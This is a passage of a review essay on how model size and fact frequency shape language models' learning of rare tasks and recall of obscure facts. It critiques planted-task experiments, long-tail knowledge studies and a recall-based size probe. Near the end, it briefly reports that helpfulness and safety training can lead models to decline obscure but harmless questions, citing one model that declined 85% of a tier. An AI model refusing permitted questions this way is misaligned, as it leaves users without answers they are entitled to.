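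This effect of dimension could help wide networks, because updates nearly at right angles disturb each other less. But it would apply to almost any pair of tasks, even before training, so it isn't evidence that large models have learned their frequent tasks well enough for the gradients from those tasks to fade. Cosine similarity can't test that idea, because it ignores the size of the gradients.

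### Was the comparison between sizes fair?

Huang and colleagues trained all five models with the same peak step size, 0.0003. They took the designs of the four smaller models from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which set the step size separately for each model because unsuitable settings can distort comparisons between sizes. *DataDecide* used 0.014 for the 4M model, 0.0084 for the 20M model and 0.0021 for the 1B model, or 47, 28 and 7 times Huang and colleagues' value. Huang and colleagues also used larger batches, especially compared with *DataDecide*'s for the small models, and larger batches usually allow larger steps. The small models were therefore probably further from their best settings than the large ones.

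In the linear theory, smaller steps slow learning and forgetting by the same factor, so they can't create a lasting limit, but they can make a slow model look stuck. Comparing models at the same loss on web text partly corrects for this, because steps that are too small should slow learning on ordinary text too. Learning a rare task might slow down more, though, and measuring how much would require training each model with a suitable step size.

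The smallest model has fewer layers than the other four, but this is a lesser concern. Those four all have 16 layers, so depth can't explain the trend among them. The order of the tokens is also already present in the first layer.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test over-trained models or models above 4 billion parameters, and that they tested only frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo models learn from ordinary text. They also didn't vary complexity, because it is hard to define for natural tasks. Two planted tasks with different passage lengths can't show how complexity affects the model size needed.

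By the usual standard of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 29 million parameters is heavily over-trained after 210 billion tokens, so its plateau is unlikely to come from a shortage of text. It could still come from a shortage of examples, because at one instance per batch the model saw the task only about 50,000 times. Huang and colleagues accept that the experiments therefore can't rule out sample efficiency as part of the explanation.

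### Comparing countries

A later paper, which shares an author with the planted-task experiments, used a more natural task and larger models. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil has the larger area. They first trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with sentences making such comparisons. The models learned the task when these sentences made up 0.1% of the data, but not at 0.01%. The runs were too short to show whether the models at 0.01% would eventually have learned the task.

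Chan and colleagues found that models that hadn't learned the task first tended to choose the country that appeared more often in the training text, rather than guess at random. Later, they tended to choose whichever country was in a particular position in the question. Models that never learned the task stayed at this second stage.

Chan and colleagues then examined published OLMo-2 models, which had trained on natural text without any planted sentences. The model with 32 billion parameters learned to compare the areas of countries after about 400 billion tokens, and the one with 13 billion after about 1 trillion. The models with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters never learned it.

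The 13-billion-parameter model is about 2.5 times smaller and needed 2.5 times as many tokens. If smaller models were only slower, this would suggest that the number of tokens needed is inversely proportional to model size. The 7-billion-parameter model would then need just under 2 trillion tokens, but it trained on about 4 trillion without learning the task. This suggests that it was not just slow, although two models are a weak basis for a trend. The 1-billion-parameter model would need about 13 trillion tokens, far more than it saw, so slowness alone could explain its failure.

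Chan and colleagues say that the two smaller models lack the capacity for the task. But unlike the planted comparison, this task also requires a model to have learned the countries' areas. In the training text for OLMo-2, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. A small model might be able to compare two areas and still fail because it hasn't learned how large Luxembourg is.

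## Model size and the recall of rare facts

Researchers who plant a task in the training text know exactly how often it appears. Those who study naturally occurring facts, such as where Dante was born, have to estimate the frequency, often without access to the text. But they can study published models hundreds of times larger than those in the planted-task experiments.

### Estimating how often a fact appears

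In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The count is rough, because a document can mention both without connecting them. They checked 300 matching documents by hand and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

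Counting the documents that mention one of the two names, such as Dante or Florence, predicts a model's accuracy less well than counting those that mention both. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count for either name alone would not have predicted whether a model answered correctly.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues estimated how rare a fact is from the monthly views of its subject's Wikipedia page. Page views are easy to collect and available even when a model's training text isn't public. But they measure interest in the subject, and a popular subject can have obscure facts. For example, thousands of documents name a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened.

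In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) compared how well models recalled facts about little-known and better-known places and institutions. For those with articles in at most five language editions of Wikipedia, the models got 30% of names and 26% of founding years right. For those with articles in 16 or more, the models got 73% of names but only 47% of founding years right. Li also found that some heavily cited researchers seemed unknown to the models only because a database had credited them with papers by other people with the same names.

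Random errors of this kind usually make the link between frequency and recall look weaker than it is.

### Does size help more with common facts or rare ones?

Kandpal and colleagues tested several families of models, including BLOOM, which ranges from 560 million to 176 billion parameters. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had around 10 relevant training documents, and more than 55% of those that had 10,000. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions weren't harder in themselves.

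To test whether frequency was the cause, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, because the first model already answered them poorly. This is good evidence that frequency affects recall, but it doesn't test the effect of size because they retrained only one size of model.

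"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" compares BLOOM models of different sizes. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). The paper extends this line to estimate that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who can look up the answer, though its introduction gives 10¹⁵. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because the models span only about 2.5 orders of magnitude in size and the larger estimate extends the line by almost seven more.

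Mallen and colleagues wrote 14,000 questions about subjects of widely varying popularity and tested ten models on them. Larger models did better overall, but most of the improvement was on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since a model can often infer a person's nationality from their name.

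In Mallen and colleagues' data, increasing model size improved recall of popular facts more than obscure ones, but Kandpal and colleagues describe it as highly beneficial for rare facts. Mallen and colleagues suggest that earlier studies used questions about popular subjects. This is plausible, since one of Kandpal and colleagues' two question sets mostly asks about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. Facts that counted as rare in one study may have been fairly common in the other, though nobody has converted page views and document counts to a common measure.

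The results conflict less than the summaries do. Kandpal and colleagues also found large gains on common facts. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest. Mallen and colleagues agree that larger models can recall less popular facts, but they don't expect models of any practical size to recall many of the least popular ones.

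We would expect both findings if recall follows an S-shaped curve as models grow. Extra size then adds little when a model recalls almost nothing, a lot in the middle of the curve, and little again near the top. Chan and colleagues found that models with 163 million parameters, at the bottom of the curve, couldn't reliably learn rare facts from natural text, which is partly why they added artificial sentences to the training data.

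### A joint formula for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) fitted such a curve in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from energy, with 8.6 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier against databases, and a language model judged whether the reference was relevant. They multiplied the two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

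The main fit used 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped curve. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic, while model size alone explains 42%.

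The formula shows how two people could look at the same models and disagree about rare facts:

| Works on the topic | Quality at 10 billion parameters | Quality at 100 billion | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 2.3 |

The larger model gains more on the common topic in absolute terms and more on the rare one in proportion.

The formula also shows how much larger a model must be to keep the same quality on a rarer topic. If a topic has a tenth as many works, 0.46 × log₁₀ S falls by 0.46. To offset this, log₁₀ P has to rise by 0.46/1.48 = 0.31, which means a model about 2.0 times as large. When Smith and colleagues scored only whether the title was real, the coefficients were 2.08 for log₁₀ P and 0.52 for log₁₀ S, so the model would have to be about 1.8 times as large.

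Doubling the model's size is a surprisingly small increase for a tenfold drop in S. In the experiments that mixed invented biographies into web text, the measured relation between size and frequency implies that a model must be about 7.4 times as large to recall facts that appear a tenth as often. The results probably differ because S measures the size of a topic. When a topic has ten times as many works, its best-known papers aren't mentioned ten times as often, because many of the extra works add new facts instead of repeating old ones. The two results would agree if those papers were mentioned only 2.3 times as often. The factor of 2 therefore applies to the size of a topic and shouldn't be used for the frequency of a single fact.

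In Smith and colleagues' data on individual papers, the median number of citations among correctly recalled references fell as models grew, from 2,419 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model. Across ten models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 2.2-fold fall in the median. But each model could give any ten references. A large model that lists famous papers may also be able to recall thousands of obscure ones, so the median probably understates how far its recall extends.

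Some models scored far from the formula's prediction. The formula predicts the same score for the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, but they scored 0.32 and 0.05, respectively. Qwen3's references looked like filled-in templates, with an author called Smith in all 24 topics. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, scored 0.36, while the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.61. Of the 38 models, all but Grok 3 did better on topics with more works.

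Smith and colleagues read the formula as a sign of superposition, in which frequency strengthens a fact's signal and model size reduces the noise from overlap. They say the theory motivates the formula but doesn't prove it. The fit is weak evidence for the theory, because a straight line explains 57% of the variation, nearly as much as the curve does. A model that stores each fact completely or not at all would also produce a smooth curve once scores are averaged over many facts.

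Their longest extrapolation is also doubtful. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach a quality of 0.90 on rural school dropout, but the published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and the largest model in the fit has 0.4 trillion.

### Estimating a model's size from what it recalls

Li turned the relation around and used recall to estimate the size of models whose makers keep it secret. His test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, of which 1,311 survived a check for ambiguity. Many of the hard ones ask for the founding year of an obscure institution, or for the field and one piece of work of a little-known computer scientist. He gave the test to 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With N in billions, the fitted line is roughly

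accuracy = 24% + 15.9% × log₁₀ N

where the constant of 24 is worked out from his published estimates. R² is 0.91, much higher than in Smith and colleagues' study, partly because each point averages over a whole test instead of ten references. When Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.5.

The effect of size depended strongly on the tier:

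| Tier | Percentage points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 7.2 |
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 7 (hardest) | 2.2 |

This S-shaped pattern matches both of the 2022 studies, but Li partly built it into the test. He sorted the questions using six reference models of increasing size, so a tier-4 question is one the fourth model answered and the third didn't. He also dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong. Dropping them removes ambiguous questions, but it also selects for questions on which size helps. Leaving out one model at a time doesn't correct for this, because the questions stay the same. The high R² is therefore better evidence that the test measures model size than that size determines recall in general.

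Some models were still far off the line. Nemotron, with 70 billion parameters, scored like a model with 490 billion, while Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, scored like one with 18 billion.

Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. Among such models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better (R² = 0.67) than the number used per token (R² = 0.41). Smith and colleagues also found that total size fitted their results. If this is right, recall of rare facts depends more on how much a model can store than on how much computation it does per token.

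The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, a stronger claim than its data supported. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This inflated the scores of small models, which lose many points for confident wrong answers. They also flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and stopped penalising wrong answers, and his revised estimate is 4.7 trillion.

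The estimate changes by a factor of six depending on the scoring rule, so it isn't much use for sizing a particular model. After the corrections, however, accuracy still rose with the logarithm of model size, and newer models still showed no clear advantage over older ones of the same size. Among 100 models released between 2023 and 2026, the estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, with an interval that includes zero.

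### How many facts fit in a model?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, directly measured how much knowledge models store, in bits, by training them only on invented biographies. If a person's birth city is equally likely to be any of 200 cities, it contains log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information. A birth date contained 16 bits, and a whole biography, which also included university, subject, employer and pronoun, contained 47.6.

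Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of factual information per parameter, regardless of their width and depth, when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. None stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

If this holds for a model with 7 billion parameters, the model could store 14 billion bits, at 2 bits per parameter. That is enough for the biographies of about 294 million people, or almost 1.8 billion separate facts, not counting the bits needed to store their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

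Yet models of this size fail on many questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. One reason is that a model must be trained on a fact many times to learn it. If a biography takes 70 tokens, training on 294 million biographies 1,000 times each takes about 20 trillion tokens. Most facts in ordinary text appear far fewer than 1,000 times.

The other text in the training data makes matters worse. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with low-value text that made up seven eighths of the tokens, and measured how much of the useful knowledge the models kept. Applying their ratios to the same 7-billion-parameter model gives:

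| Appearances of each fact | Other text | Bits per parameter | Biographies stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 2 | 294 million |
| 100 | none | 1 | 147 million |
| 1,000 | 7/8 of tokens | 0.8 | 113 million |
| 300 | 7/8 of tokens | 0.3 | 49 million |
| 100 | 7/8 of tokens | 0.05 | 7 million |

When each fact appeared 100 times in training, adding the other text cut storage of these facts by a factor of 20, a loss much like the one below the thresholds in the biography-mixing experiments. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker in front of every useful passage, the loss shrank to a factor of 2. A marker adds no parameters, so most of the loss can't have come from a lack of capacity, but from training that didn't use the available capacity for these facts.

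Later measurements have changed the estimated limit somewhat. Li reports that Morris and colleagues used a different method in 2025 and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would raise the best case above to about 530 million biographies. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested small sets of extra parameters added to an existing model and measured up to 2.00 bits per parameter on random sequences, which is a lower bound on their capacity. Li also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

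These numbers are upper limits. A model with 7 million parameters can't hold more than about 14 million bits (or 25 million on the later estimate), but we can't tell from these limits which facts a model with spare capacity will learn.

### Facts compared with skills

All the comparisons between published models are observational, and a larger model often also differs in its training data, optimiser or maker. The sixfold gap between Llama and Qwen3 at 8 billion parameters shows how much these differences can matter. The BLOOM comparison is better controlled because the models share a training collection, and the flat trend over time makes it less likely that large models recall more simply because they are newer.

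Compressing a finished model by storing its parameters less precisely also holds the training data fixed. Allen-Zhu and Li found that reducing each parameter to 8 bits did no harm, while reducing it to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily compressed small models still write rare words that they can no longer define. This suggests that rare knowledge depends on storage, although compression also damages a model in ways that training a smaller one wouldn't.

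Recall tests can also miss facts that a model has stored. Developers usually train a model further to be helpful and safe, and Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that this can teach it to avoid obscure questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the questions on Li's fifth tier, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85%. Claude Sonnet 4's overall score was also 21.5 points lower. On Li's line, this would make it about one-twentieth the size of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is hard to believe.

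Even a perfect recall test would show only which facts a model can recall at the end of training. If a larger model recalled more, the test would not show whether this was because it has more capacity or because it learns and forgets at different rates.

One advantage of recall as evidence about capacity is that a network has to store arbitrary facts, such as founding years, so the number of bits they take up sets a minimum size for the network. Giving a model the missing text removes much of the problem. A model with 2.7 billion parameters and a search system that fetched a relevant Wikipedia passage beat the unaided GPT-3 on Mallen and colleagues' 4,000 least popular questions. The small model could read and use the facts when given them, so its limitation was in what it had stored.

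Model size may limit rule-based skills, such as addition, less than it limits recall of rare facts. Li found that, at a fixed model size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require reasoning, rose by about 2 percentage points a month, while recall of obscure facts stayed flat. Some of that rise may come from training aimed at such tests. Still, developers have found ways to improve reasoning without adding parameters, but have not done so for recall of obscure facts. A small model's failure at a rare skill is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting limit than its failure to recall an obscure date.
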